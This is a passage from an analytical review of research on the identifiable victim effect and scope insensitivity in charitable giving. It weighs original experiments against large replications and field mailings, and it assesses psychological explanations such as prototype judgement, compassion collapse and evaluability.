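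Study 4 tried to change people's frame of mind without mentioning famine. Before reading the letter, some of the 165 participants worked out problems such as how far an object travels in 360 seconds at five feet per minute. Others answered questions such as what they felt when they heard the word "baby". The people who had done calculations gave Rokia, the identified victim, about half as much as the others did. Donations to statistical victims differed little between the groups.

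Study 4 had no group that did neither task, so it cannot show by itself whether calculating lowered gifts to Rokia or thinking about feelings raised them. The feeling group's $2.34 is close to what people gave Rokia in Studies 1 and 3 without doing either task first, which suggests that calculating lowered gifts. The paper also reports the same test statistic with different significance levels for two comparisons in this study, so at least one figure is a misprint.

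Only Studies 1 and 3 compare Rokia with the statistics without a lesson or priming. If the groups were of equal size, about 165 people took part in this comparison. That is a small sample for such an influential result. The rest of the paper depends on the result, because a lesson can remove a preference for the identified victim only if people have that preference to begin with.

### One child or eight

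Kogut and Ritov varied the number of victims. They also addressed Jenni and Loewenstein's explanation by keeping the proportion of victims saved the same. The expensive drug in the story would save either all of the sick children or none. In their first study, a single child drew significantly more than an undescribed one only when the details included a picture, not when they gave just a name and age.

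Their second study repeated the four main versions with 112 students and also measured feelings on a seven-point scale.

| | Average offer, in shekels | Distress | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child, identified | 52.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| One child, unidentified | 36.1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Eight children, identified | 29.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Eight children, unidentified | 45.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

Identifying a single child raised both the amount people offered and the distress they felt, but identifying a group of eight did not, as the singularity effect predicts. Empathy barely changed. People offered about 15 shekels less to the identified group than to the unidentified one. That difference was not significant by itself, but it accounts for nearly half of the contrast between one child and eight. The theory predicted no change for the group, so part of its apparent support comes from a difference it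 did not predict.

In a third study, 78 students could donate from the 10 shekels they had just earned and add more of their own money. They gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to eight identified children (d of about 0.7). This shows that the earlier preference for one identified child held when people gave real money. But every child in the study was identified, so it tested the effect of number, not identification. Kogut and Ritov also cautioned that their victims were attractive young children from the donors' own society, and that other victims might not produce the same pattern.

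### Pooling the experiments

Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis covered 41 comparisons from 13 articles. The average correlation between identification and helping was 0.05, equivalent to a difference of about 0.10 standard deviations (d). In a $5 donation task, where individual gifts typically have a standard deviation of about $2, that is about 20 cents.

The effect differed with the number of identified victims, as Kogut and Ritov would have expected. When a single victim was identified, the correlation was 0.10, or a d of about 0.20. When several were identified, it was −0.09, and the range of uncertainty just included zero. Lee and Feeley examined 15 features of the experiments that might explain the varying results, and only the number of identified victims made a significant difference. Pictures seemed to increase the effect, but the difference between studies with and without them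 was well within the range of chance.

Some choices in the meta-analysis pulled its average down. From Study 1 of the Rokia paper, it included both the ordinary comparison and the one among people who had just read the lesson. The lesson was designed to remove the gap and more or less did, so the second comparison is weak evidence of how people respond to a normal appeal. The meta-analysis also left out Small and Loewenstein's experiments, on the grounds that the recipients were not really victims. It therefore measures the effect of personal details and doesn't test the cleaner comparison between a recipient already chosen and one about to be chosen.

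Lee and Feeley found little evidence of publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more readily than others. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data with methods that estimate and correct for this bias. They found moderate evidence of bias, and correcting for it reduced the average correlation from 0.05 to 0.002. The data were about 15 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one.

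The two averages differ so much because the largest experiments found almost nothing. One of them, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. Lee and Feeley's method assumes that the true effect differs from one experiment to another, so it gives small experiments considerable weight. The bias correction discounts strong results from small experiments and relies more on the large ones. Which is better depends on why the small experiments found larger effects. Perhaps they used more moving appeals under closer supervision, and the difference is real. But the same pattern would appear if researchers had selectively published results that were strong by chance, and in that case the corrected average is nearer the truth.

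### Two large replications

New experiments can avoid this problem if researchers commit to a plan before collecting data and publish the result whatever it is. Maier and colleagues replicated the Rokia experiments this way and found no identifiable victim effect. FORRT's replication atlas, in its entry for Small and colleagues, gives the result as a partial eta squared of .000, with an upper limit of .003. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in donations that a factor accounts for, after setting aside the effects of the other factors. Identification accounted for about 6% in the original Study 1 and at most 0.3% in the replication. For two equal groups, 0.3% corresponds to a d of about 0.11.

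*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with 2,003 Americans recruited online. Each participant read about one sick child or eight, with or without names and pictures, then imagined having earned $5 and chose how much to donate. Some versions also said that the children were American or Russian. After the planned exclusions, about 230 people remained for each version, compared with 28 in the original.

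In the replication, identifying a single child had no detectable effect on offers, and neither did the combination of identification and number of children. The combination accounted for essentially none of the variation, compared with 6.2% in the original study. Ratings of distress and empathy showed no sign of the singularity effect either, although people who felt more distress tended to offer more.

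The replication did not find the singularity effect, but people were still insensitive to scope. They offered roughly the same amount whether the drug would save one life or eight.

### Could the replications have missed it?

Hypothetical money can't explain why Majumder and colleagues failed to replicate the result of Kogut and Ritov's second study, because both studies used it. But imagining a gift may not stir the feelings that a real appeal does, so the replication is not a direct test of Kogut and Ritov's third study, in which students gave real shekels. In the meta-analysis, experiments with real donations had a slightly higher average correlation than the rest (0.08), but the difference was not significant.

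People who answer online surveys for pay may also read carelessly or feel little, but they do respond to other features of an appeal. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) found several other biases in giving among 1,403 Americans recruited on the same platform. Participants favoured their own group (d = 0.52), preferred charities with less apparent waste (d = 0.70) and liked to spread money over several charities. Some of these tests probably made the relevant difference easier to notice than it is for someone who sees only one appeal. The replication provides better evidence because each participant saw only one version. Majumder and colleagues found that people offered less to identified Russian children than to identified American ones (d of about 0.24), so their survey could detect fairly small differences between appeals.

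The objection about changed materials is stronger. Kogut and Ritov let people name any sum, while the replication offered whole dollars from $0 to $5. The average was about $3, and in one version 36% of people chose the maximum, so the scale could not show whether they would have given more. The replication also blurred the photographs slightly and replaced Israeli names with American ones. These changes might have weakened a real effect, but a $5 limit did not prevent Small and colleagues from finding a large gap or hide the lower offers to Russian children. If the effect depends on a sharp photograph and an open-ended question, it is also much less general than its reputation suggests.

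Another possibility is that the effect exists only in certain people or moods. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones when put into a negative mood, but not when put into a positive one. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many, and suggests that analytical thinking or donors' motives might explain why results conflict. These ideas are reasonable, but they are easy to come up with after a null result, because two samples always differ in something. A large experiment designed in advance to test the effect of mood would be more convincing than using mood to explain why an earlier experiment found no effect.

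### Feelings without gifts

*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) repeatedly compared appeals with and without a picture or description of a child. The studies found that identifying the child made people feel more but did not make them more willing to donate, though researchers often treat the two effects as one. Willingness to donate did not rise even when participants were asked to imagine the child, which was meant to strengthen the emotional effect.

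The researchers then used material that had produced the effect before, comparing a description of a hospital's work with a personal letter from parents to their child who had died of cancer. The letter aroused more emotion but significantly lowered willingness to donate. The test is imperfect because a donor can no longer help that child, and the hospital's description may have made clearer what money could do. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that identification increases giving by arousing emotion. Majumder and colleagues found no effect of identification on either feelings or giving, so whether identification arouses emotion depends on the material.

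A later experiment gives some support to the Study 3 finding that statistics reduced giving to Rokia. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026) compared videos that told a human story, presented data or did both. After adjustment for how upset people felt, those who saw the combined video gave about 26 cents less than those who saw the story alone. But differences in how upset people felt did not explain most of the reduction, so the experiment offers little support for the idea that numbers lower donations by dampening emotion. With the same adjustment, people who saw only the data did not give significantly less than those who saw only the story.

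Advice to fundraisers also conflicts. *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, a review of 21 systematic reviews, lists emphasising individual beneficiaries among the best-supported techniques. A 2025 research note by Vuković recommends a single beneficiary for a lone appeal and five or six when donors compare several appeals. By contrast, the sociologist René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam reviewed replications of research on giving and concluded that the identifiable-victim effect had not held up in field experiments or in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that about 60% of the replications of giving research the team found agreed with the original study.

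These recommendations conflict partly because they are based on different evidence. A review of reviews is subject to any publication bias in the underlying studies, however many reviews it includes. Bekkers and colleagues looked specifically at replications, where effects were consistently weaker than in the original studies. Their evidence deserves more weight on this question.

### How much confidence each version deserves

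Showing people one named and pictured child instead of statistics probably has an average effect on donations close to zero in the kind of experiment that made the idea famous. Particular appeals could still work well, and those with a good photograph may be among them. But adding a name and a face would probably increase donations by a d of about 0.1 at best, compared with 0.9 in the first Rokia study. The claim that teaching people about the effect makes them less generous deserves even less confidence, because it depends on that effect being real.

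The evidence for the singularity effect is also mixed. Kogut and Ritov found it twice with hypothetical offers, and the early meta-analysis supported their result, but a replication with about eight times as many people per version found no effect. The effect may still appear with real money or stronger photographs, but that is now a hypothesis to test.

In the strong version of the effect, people help one identified victim even though the same gift would save several unidentified ones. This requires identification to matter enough to outweigh the extra lives. There is so little sign that it matters even when the number of lives is equal that we have no good reason to assume donors generally choose this way.

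The large replications did not test whether people give more when the recipient has already been chosen. In the study by Majumder and colleagues, even the unidentified child was already a particular patient in a hospital. The study varied how much people knew about the child, not whether the child had already been chosen. Its null result therefore does not contradict Small and Loewenstein. It counts against them only indirectly, because they expected that if merely drawing a number increased generosity, names and faces would increase it more.

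This version is plausible but unproven, and a new experiment could test it cheaply. If the true effect is as large as the one in Pittsburgh (d of about 0.26), researchers would need about 240 people in each condition, roughly twice as many as Small and Loewenstein had, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

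## Do the patterns appear in real giving?

People in a donation experiment have usually agreed to read the appeal, and they often give from money the researchers have just paid them. Ordinary donors can throw a letter away unread, and their gifts come out of their own income. Charities can test appeals under these conditions by randomly choosing which version each supporter receives. Researchers call this a natural field experiment because the supporters don't know they are taking part.

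### Letters to past donors

For *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving* (2014), Lesner and Rasmussen mailed fundraising letters to 25,797 past donors to a charity. One version focused on a single identifiable victim and another on statistical victims. The identifiable-victim letter did not bring in significantly larger donations.

A mailing this large can detect small effects, though not as small as the headcount suggests, because most people don't reply to fundraising letters. If 10,000 people received each version and 5% of those who got the statistical letter gave something, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 5.9%. A d of 0.1, roughly the most that a name and a face seem to add in the large online replications, would mean a rise to about 7%, which the experiment would almost certainly detect. But it could easily miss a rise to 5.3%, which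 would still be valuable to a charity that sends millions of letters.

Lesner and Rasmussen also tracked what people gave to the charity's other campaigns. They found some evidence that receiving a letter reduced those gifts, so part of what a mailing raises may be money the charity would have received anyway. The two letters did not differ in their effect on those gifts.

*Cues Attention and Charitable Giving* reports a field experiment with 105,000 past donors in which the wording of an appeal strongly affected giving. Mentioning fellow donors was meant to increase giving but reduced it by 33%. A plausible reason is that it made people think of needs close to home instead of global ones.

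Neither the mailing nor the large online replications tested Small and Loewenstein's finding that people give more when the recipient has already been chosen.

### One girl or many

Unlike the statistical letter, the original Rokia letter had a photograph. It also told a story, explained what a gift would do for its subject and dealt only with a child. Hart, Lane and Chinn, in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, removed the last three differences in an online experiment with 1,085 Americans. Their two texts were identical except that "girls across the East African country of Kenya" replaced Rokia's name in one of them. Each text appeared with a photograph of one child, a map or no picture.

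The researchers told participants that they might win $50 in a draw and asked how much of it they would give. The average pledge was $7.89. The reported test statistic implies that the average pledges for one girl and for many differed by no more than about 5 cents. Given the spread of answers, the true difference could be as much as $1.60 in either direction, a fifth of the average pledge. The pictures made no significant difference either.

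In another experiment, 924 people read about a fictional charity for poor mothers. The appeal described one named woman, five named women, millions of women, or one woman together with the millions. Pledges averaged $12.83 and did not differ significantly between the versions. Participants did respond to where the mothers lived, reporting stronger feelings and more willingness to volunteer when it was the United States instead of Kenya.

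Promising part of a prize that you will probably not win costs very little, so these pledges are closer to the hypothetical-donation replications than to a mailing, and they are not field evidence. The experiments show that people pledge about the same when the letters match, which suggests that some of the original gap came from the photograph, the story or the explanation of what a gift would do. The original gap may also have been partly due to chance.

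### Adding evidence to a story

Karlan and Wood (2017), in *The Effect of Effectiveness*, tested letters from Freedom from Hunger, an American charity. Every letter told a story about one person the charity had helped, and some letters added scientific evidence that its programme worked. On average, the evidence changed neither the likelihood of giving nor the size of gifts. But it made people who had previously given large amounts more likely to give, and increased how much they gave, while it made people who had previously given small amounts less likely to give.

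Karlan and Wood see this as consistent with two types of donor. Some give for the "warm glow", the satisfaction of giving itself, and analysis puts them off. Others care mainly about what their money achieves, so they welcome the evidence. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers randomly assigned the letters but couldn't randomly assign who was a large donor. Large donors may also be richer, or more attached to the charity. *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials, adds that the evidence made no significant difference to infrequent donors, perhaps because they were less likely to read the letters.

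A research note from ERNOP (2026), a European network of philanthropy researchers, divides donors by their values instead. Across three experiments and a survey, abstract appeals increased helping among people who put little weight on loyalty. Concrete appeals increased helping among people who valued loyalty highly, but only in two of the four studies. If donors do differ in these ways, opposite effects in different groups can cancel out and produce an average effect of zero. Researchers who look through enough subgroups will also find some differences by chance, so they should name the groups before testing a new mailing.

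Karlan and Wood's result doesn't refute the earlier finding that statistics reduced gifts to Rokia, because the two studies added different kinds of information. Famine statistics can make a small gift seem useless, whereas evidence that a programme works should make the gift seem more useful.

*Evaluating Affective Objectives*, a 2026 study by Elsie Lee-Robbins and Eytan Adar, is a closer comparison. They showed 460 online participants a video of about five and a half minutes on hunger and displacement in Somalia, then let them donate from a real $2 bonus.

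| Video | Average gift |
|---|---|
| Photographs and stories of people | $1.02 |
| Charts and statistics | $0.86 |
| Both | $0.75 |

Only the gap between the first and last rows is statistically significant (d ≈ 0.3). The combined video switched between people and charts several times, which may have made it harder to follow. The human video featured several individuals and families, so it tested a style of storytelling rather than the effect of a single identifiable victim. The type of video had no significant overall effect on any of the five feelings the researchers measured, including sympathy and distress.

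### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy, drowned on 2 September 2015. More than 20 million people saw a photograph of his body on a Turkish beach on social media, and newspapers around the world put it on their front pages. By then the Syrian war had killed about 250,000 people, by a conservative estimate. The Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees on 4 August, so its records cover the weeks before and after the photograph.

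| Period | Average given per day (kronor) | Multiple of the week before |
|---|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 | 1 |
| First week after | 1,908,437 | 56 |
| Second week after | 404,626 | 12 |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 | 1.7 |

These totals leave out single gifts of more than a million kronor. Donations fell by almost four-fifths between the first week and the second, and by the sixth week they were not significantly above their earlier level. Regular giving lasted longer. The number of people signing up for monthly donations rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and few of them had cancelled by January. (The published cancellation rate of 0.02% would be less than one person, so it is probably a misprint for 2%.)

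The number of gifts rose more than a hundredfold in the first week, even faster than the money, so the average gift must have shrunk by over 40%. The surge came from more people giving. In Small and Loewenstein's laboratory game, by contrast, identification raised the amounts people gave but hardly changed how many gave.

The records don't show how much of the surge was due to the photograph rather than to other events that week. Refugees were already leading the news, and on the night of 4 September Germany and Austria agreed to admit thousands who were stranded in Hungary. EBA (2016), a Swedish committee that studies foreign aid, reports that Save the Children also received 2 million kronor in a single day, and that practically every organisation working with refugees noticed the surge, so a successful Red Cross campaign can't be the whole explanation. Isolating the photograph's effect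 would require a comparable group of Swedes who followed the same news without seeing it, and there was no such group.

The surge also doesn't quite fit the identifiable victim effect, because donors could no longer help Alan Kurdi, and their money went to refugees they knew only as a group. If the photograph caused the surge, a known victim increased giving to statistical victims. The fund's records can't show how people had responded to four years of rising death tolls, or whether 250,000 deaths had moved anyone, because the fund was less than a month old when the photograph appeared.

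People remember the case because the response was so large, which makes it a poor guide to the usual effect of photographs. *The More Who Die, the Less We Care* (Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues, 2021) points out that the drowning of 700 refugees some months later drew little coverage or compassion. Editors also decide which victims to present as individuals. *Media Coverage of War Victims* (2025) found that Western journalists reporting on Israel and Gaza were more likely to portray Israeli victims as identifiable individuals, and mostly represented Palestinian victims as an undifferentiated group. If readers then gave more to the victims they knew by name, the names might be the cause, but so might whatever led journalists to name those victims.

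### Emotional language as death tolls rise

Bhatia and colleagues also examined whether people write about deaths less emotionally when more people have died. They searched for a number followed by a phrase such as "people died" in *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, online news from 2010 to 2016, and Reddit comments, and found about 118,000 texts. They scored each text by averaging the ratings that people had given to its words, from 1 for the most negative to 9 for the most positive.

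In both news collections, the language was most negative in articles that mentioned between 10 and 99 deaths and least negative in those that mentioned 1,000 or more. Reddit comments showed no such pattern. In all three collections, words became less intense and angry words became rarer as tolls rose. Sadness fell in online news and on Reddit but rose slightly in the *New York Times*.

With so many texts, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. In the two news collections, after adjustment for the type of event, a thousandfold increase in deaths is associated with a rise of only 0.02 to 0.03 points on the nine-point scale. Articles that mention terrorism score about 0.08 points lower than others. The title's claim that people care less when more die is therefore much stronger than the evidence supports. The results fit scope insensitivity better, since the language hardly changes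 across an enormous range of death tolls.

Even that conclusion applies to prose, not donations. A report of one murder describes violence, while a report of a famine may also discuss aid and government policy, which call for calmer words. Bhatia and colleagues adjusted for mentions of war, famine and other contexts, and found similar results when they scored only the words near the death toll. They acknowledge that their method can't show what the writer felt.

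### Noticing an appeal and responding to it

In both the mailing and the large online replications, describing one known victim did little, on average, to increase giving. None of the field experiments changed how many people a gift would help while keeping the rest of the appeal the same, so the evidence for scope insensitivity still comes mainly from surveys and from experiments with small sums.

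The Red Cross surge is far larger than anything in the laboratory, and part of the reason may be that it includes a step that experiments leave out. Average giving in a population depends on three things:

share who notice the appeal × share of those who give × average gift

Laboratory experiments can't detect whether a victim's face helps a story reach the front page, because nearly all participants read the appeal. Mailings don't fully capture any such effect either, because a story inside an envelope can't affect whether someone opens it. News coverage of foreign disasters increases with the number of deaths, especially between countries with close social ties, so large numbers can also increase the share of people who see a story.

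Attention and concern are therefore easy to confuse in donation records. Many of the Swedes who gave to the Red Cross in early September may have cared about refugees in late August too, but had nothing to prompt them to think about the issue. Treating the totals as a measure of altruistic weight would imply that Swedes cared more than fifty times as much in early September as in late August.

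## Why would people respond this way?

The only well-supported pattern to explain is that people respond weakly to numbers. It is much less certain that they give more help to a known victim, or that they help less as the number of victims grows. Psychologists developed most of their explanations before the large replications, and designed several to explain the less certain patterns. It therefore matters little whether an explanation can account for why an appeal about Rokia raised more money than one about a famine.

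As Markowitz and colleagues note, the main accounts don't exclude one another. Two or three could be true at once, perhaps for different people or appeals, so it's hard for any single experiment to rule one out.

### One bird standing for all

Daniel Kahneman and colleagues explained the oil-pond survey by what Kahneman called judgement by prototype, in which people judge a category by a typical member and neglect its size. This tendency isn't specific to charity. Someone who reads the questionnaire probably pictures a single exhausted bird stuck in black oil. How bad that picture makes them feel largely determines how much they offer, and the picture is the same whether the text mentions 2,000 birds or 200,000.

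Much of the support for this explanation comes from other kinds of judgement. When people look back on a painful medical procedure, they mostly ignore how long it lasted. Adding milder pain at the end makes the procedure seem less unpleasant, even though it increases the total pain. People also put too little weight on the size of a sample when they draw conclusions from it. If the same habit of mind explains all of these results, the bird result was not caused by a badly written survey.

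Kahneman and Ilana Ritov ran a more specific test with questions about wildlife, varying both the species and the size of its decline. Some people rated the importance of the problem, and others said how much of a $40 contribution they would divert to it. If people valued a loss by multiplying how much they care about one animal by the number lost, the gap between a popular species and an unpopular one should widen as the losses grow. Instead, the effects of species and size of decline added together. For example, if dolphins drew a hypothetical $6 more than a less popular species after a small decline, they also drew about $6 more after a large one. People seemed to treat the size of the loss as one more feature of the case rather than as something to multiply by.

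The account also offers another reading of a survey that defenders of contingent valuation count as a success. In that survey, about the pesticide DDT in Los Angeles harbour, people offered more to restore two bird species and two fish species than to restore the fish alone. The birds were the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon, and the fish were the white croaker and the kelp bass, so people may have offered more because they like eagles rather than because the list was longer. No single typical member represents such a mixed list, and Kahneman suggested that people judge it mainly by its most valued item.

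The account's weakness is that it has to make an exception for numbers that are prominent and easy to interpret, which do affect people's answers. In an unpublished study of chlorinated drinking water, people offered about four times as much ($15.23 against $3.78) to remove a risk about 600 times as large. That is a sensitivity exponent of roughly 0.22, which is low but not zero. Kahneman's explanation is that anyone can see that a risk with several zeros after the decimal point is tiny. This is reasonable, but unless researchers can say beforehand which numbers people will find easy to interpret, the account is consistent with both flat and rising offers.

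Judgement by prototype also doesn't explain why gifts would decrease when the number of children goes from one to two, but it fits the large replications quite well. Someone who reads about a sick child with no name or photograph may imagine a specific child anyway, in which case the real name and face would add little.

### Feeling and calculation

In *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004), Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich argue that people who value things by feeling respond strongly to the first panda but hardly at all to additional ones, while people who calculate respond more evenly to each addition. In the paper's panda experiment, some people saw each animal as a photograph and others saw it as a dot. Offers rose with the number of pandas when people saw dots, but not when they saw photographs.

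Paul Slovic similarly suggests that people respond weakly to mass suffering because feelings may respond to individuals and not to totals, just as the ear picks up only some frequencies. It is also easier to imagine being one hungry person than to take the perspective of a million.

The panda result has little direct evidence behind it. FORRT's replication atlas entry for the paper, *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, lists one replication, with a "mixed" outcome. That replication repeated a different experiment, in which a reward's monetary value mattered less to people when the reward was music books than when it was cash. It found the same difference, but the difference accounted for only about 1% of the variation in answers, compared with 2% originally. In the panda experiment, the dots were also easier to count as separate animals than the repeated photograph was.

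In the Rokia experiments, doing arithmetic first reduced gifts to Rokia but did not increase gifts to the larger group of victims. If emotion were keeping people from considering the number of victims, calculating should have increased gifts to the larger group.

Identifying a recipient also doesn't reliably affect feelings in the direction the account requires. In *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making*, Wiss, Andersson and colleagues (2015) asked people to allocate vaccines. In two of three experiments, identifying a single recipient either made no difference or reduced people's willingness to help. Identifying a group had a more consistent positive effect, the reverse of the singularity effect. Where identification backfired, the reason appeared to be emotional reactance, roughly the irritation people feel when something seems to be pushing them.

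### Turning away from the many

People may suppress the strong feelings that large groups could otherwise stir. Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, argue that people expect the needs of a large group to be overwhelming or expensive, so they dampen their sympathy in advance. In a first test of part of this premise, with 61 students, those who saw pictures of eight children from Darfur expected helping to cost more than those who saw one child (4.5 against 3.3 on a seven-point scale).

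In the first experiment, 120 students read about one child or eight. All of them expected to rate their feelings afterwards, and half also expected to say how much they would donate. Students who expected only the ratings felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who also expected the donation question felt slightly less for eight, but that difference was well within the range of chance. Expecting the donation question clearly lowered compassion for the eight children and left compassion for the single child about the same. So the experiment shows a sensible rise in compassion disappearing when helping might cost money, but doesn't really show compassion collapsing.

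Cameron and Payne also measured how distant the students felt from the children, how responsible they felt, and how much they thought help would achieve. None of these changed noticeably with the number of children or the donation question. With about 30 students in each version, small changes could have gone unnoticed.

In the second experiment, sixty students looked at one, four or eight children for a minute and moved a slider to show how upset they were from moment to moment. They then filled in a questionnaire about how well they manage their emotions. Only the students who said they managed them well were less upset by larger groups. Their distress about a larger group never rose as far in the first place. If they had felt distress first and suppressed it afterwards, it would have risen and then fallen. The gap between good and poor managers of emotion became clear only after half a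 minute.

This is suggestive, but the students already differed in emotional skill, which may go along with other traits that matter. The third experiment therefore tried to change the damping itself. All 112 students expected a donation question, but some were told to stay detached and others to let themselves feel whatever came. In the detached group, distress about one child grew over the minute while distress about eight did not. In the other group, it grew for both.

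That pattern fits the theory, but one comparison doesn't. If damping explains the weak response to eight children, the students who tried to stay detached should have been less upset about the eight than the students who let themselves feel. The difference was in that direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance. Several results that support the theory only just reach statistical significance.

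*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) repeated the first experiment online with 1,177 Americans, about 300 for each version. The team included Slovic, a leading advocate of the rival view. People felt more compassion for eight children than for one (d of about 0.3), whether or not they had been told to expect a donation question. They also felt worse after seeing eight. When asked to imagine having $25 to give from, they offered about the same amount in every version.

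The retest also revealed a flaw in the original design. Telling people about the coming donation question barely changed whether they expected it. Two-thirds of those who had read about the question said they expected it, but so did 59% of those who had read nothing about it, presumably because pictures of suffering children usually come with a request for money. When Hagman and colleagues instead compared people who said they expected the question with people who said they didn't, they still found no sign of the predicted pattern. People who expected it felt slightly more compassion, not less.

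Some participants also completed a short version of the emotion questionnaire. Among the roughly 440 people in that analysis, skill at managing emotions did not change how they responded to the number of children, which is some evidence against the second experiment's result too. The third experiment was not retested here.

Hagman and colleagues reasonably conclude that it is hard to reject Slovic's explanation on the basis of the 2011 experiment, but their own data don't support it either. If feelings respond to individuals and not to groups, eight children should not have drawn more compassion than one. The retest found no collapse in compassion for either theory to explain.

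People may still avoid sympathy when acting on it would be a burden. Cameron and Payne cite a 1994 experiment by Laura Shaw, Daniel Batson and Matthew Todd, in which people who expected helping to require a large commitment chose to hear a less moving appeal. But avoiding such an appeal is different from feeling less for eight people than for one, for which the evidence is now weak.

### Impact and responsibility

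A donor might also ask what a gift would achieve and who is responsible for helping. In *Emotional reactions, perceived impact and perceived responsibility mediate the identifiable victim effect* (2015), Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström tested whether different helping effects have different causes. In the first three studies, people read four versions of a situation and rated their distress and sympathy, how much good helping would do, how responsible they felt and how motivated they were to help. Making the victims more identifiable mainly raised the ratings of distress and sympathy. Perceived impact was linked to the preference for helping a larger share of the victims, and perceived responsibility to the preference for helping one's own group.

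This separation is useful because researchers often treat all of these effects as one bias. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* (2016) also argues, based on two experiments, that identification and the number of victims affect giving by different routes. It distinguishes donors' feelings about the victim from their feelings about themselves, such as the pleasure they expect from giving.

Perceived impact is a natural explanation for the refugee-camp result. In the larger camp, about 245,000 people would still be at risk after the water was provided. Thinking about them may make helping less satisfying, so that a worthwhile act feels too small to matter. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga call this pseudoinefficacy, because the help is just as effective for those who receive it, even though others can't be reached.

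In Cameron and Payne's first experiment, by contrast, students thought help would achieve about as much for eight children as for one. The two results are compatible if people are put off by the victims they can't reach rather than by large numbers as such, since all eight children might get help. That would explain why people give less in a larger crisis, but not why they offered about the same amount however many birds were at stake, because the nets would save all the birds.

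The evidence for responsibility as an explanation is less consistent. If people feel most responsible for their own group, a victim's group should change how they respond, but the direction is unclear. Markowitz and colleagues describe 2007 studies by Kogut and Ritov in which one victim drew more help than several only when the victims belonged to the donor's own group. In later studies by the same researchers, which involved groups in conflict, identifying a victim increased help for outsiders and reduced it for insiders. The first studies varied the number of victims and the later ones varied identification, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but it would have been hard to predict both from a theory of responsibility.

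### Why mediation is weak evidence

Erlandsson and colleagues report that sympathy "completely mediated" the identifiable victim effect. In a mediation analysis, researchers test whether what they changed (here, identification) affects the outcome through something in between (here, sympathy). They multiply the estimated effect of identification on sympathy by the estimated association between sympathy and the outcome.

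Suppose a photograph raises sympathy by one point, and people who report one more point of sympathy give 40 cents more. The estimated effect through sympathy is 1 × 40 = 40 cents. If the photograph raises gifts by 40 cents in total, sympathy seems to explain the whole effect.

The second estimate is unreliable because sympathy, unlike the photograph, wasn't randomly assigned. Kind people both feel more sympathy and give more, so part of the 40 cents reflects their kindness rather than the effect of sympathy. If an extra point of sympathy causes only 10 cents of giving, the photograph must produce the other 30 cents in some other way, perhaps by making the charity look more trustworthy. In that case, the researchers would still attribute all 40 cents to sympathy.

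It is also uncertain whether sympathy comes before the decision to help. Someone who has already decided to help may report more sympathy because it fits the decision. And when "how sympathetic do you feel?" and "how motivated are you to help?" appear on the same questionnaire, people who tend to give high ratings will do so for both. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't fix any of these problems.

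A better test changes the supposed cause directly and measures whether helping changes too. Cameron and Payne tried this by instructing participants to stay detached, but they measured distress rather than donations. In the 2024 experiments, identifying a child strengthened people's feelings but did not make them more willing to donate, which also counts against sympathy as the main cause of giving.

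### Groups that look like one thing

Eight strangers are less obviously a unit than one person is, so people may find it harder to form a clear impression of them or to care about them as a group. Psychologists call how much a group seems like a unit its entitativity. According to Markowitz and colleagues, Robert Smith, David Faro and Katherine Burson proposed in 2013 that compassion fades partly because groups of victims seem to lack this unity, and that people who see a group as less cohesive are more prone to this fading. Their studies included animals as well as people.

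If this account is right, describing the same victims as a unit should bring in more help. Consistent with this, Västfjäll and colleagues found that the fall from one child to several reversed when the description made the children seem more unified. The account might also explain why Kogut and Ritov's eight children attracted so little help once each had a name, an age and a picture, because these details emphasise that the children are separate people.

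Describing the eight children as a family may also raise perceived impact, because a donor may think that one gift could help all of them or feel that the family's needs are more urgent. Unity can explain only part of the response to numbers. Seeing eight children as one unit gives a donor a reason to give as much as for a single child, but not eight times as much. Offers for a region's waterfowl stayed flat even though the waterfowl already sound like a single population.

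### A number with nothing beside it

Hsee's idea of evaluability is that a feature influences a judgement only if people can tell a good value from a bad one. Few people know how many birds die in a normal year, or how many a typical conservation programme saves, so most find it hard to judge whether 20,000 dead birds is a lot. They rely instead on something easier to judge, such as how sad the story is, even though the number is very important. When 20,000 and 200,000 appear together, anyone can see which is larger. This is why the offers for polar bears differed only when people saw both projects.

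People expect to feel more as the number of victims rises, but often they don't, according to research by Elizabeth Dunn and Claire Ashton-James that Cameron and Payne describe. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues suggest a possible reason in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, a retest of two experiments by Hsee and Zhang. People predicting their feelings usually compare several outcomes, while people experiencing an outcome have only that one in front of them. For example, someone wondering how a disaster with a thousand deaths would feel can compare it with one that killed ten, but someone who reads about the thousand deaths in the morning paper usually doesn't make that comparison.

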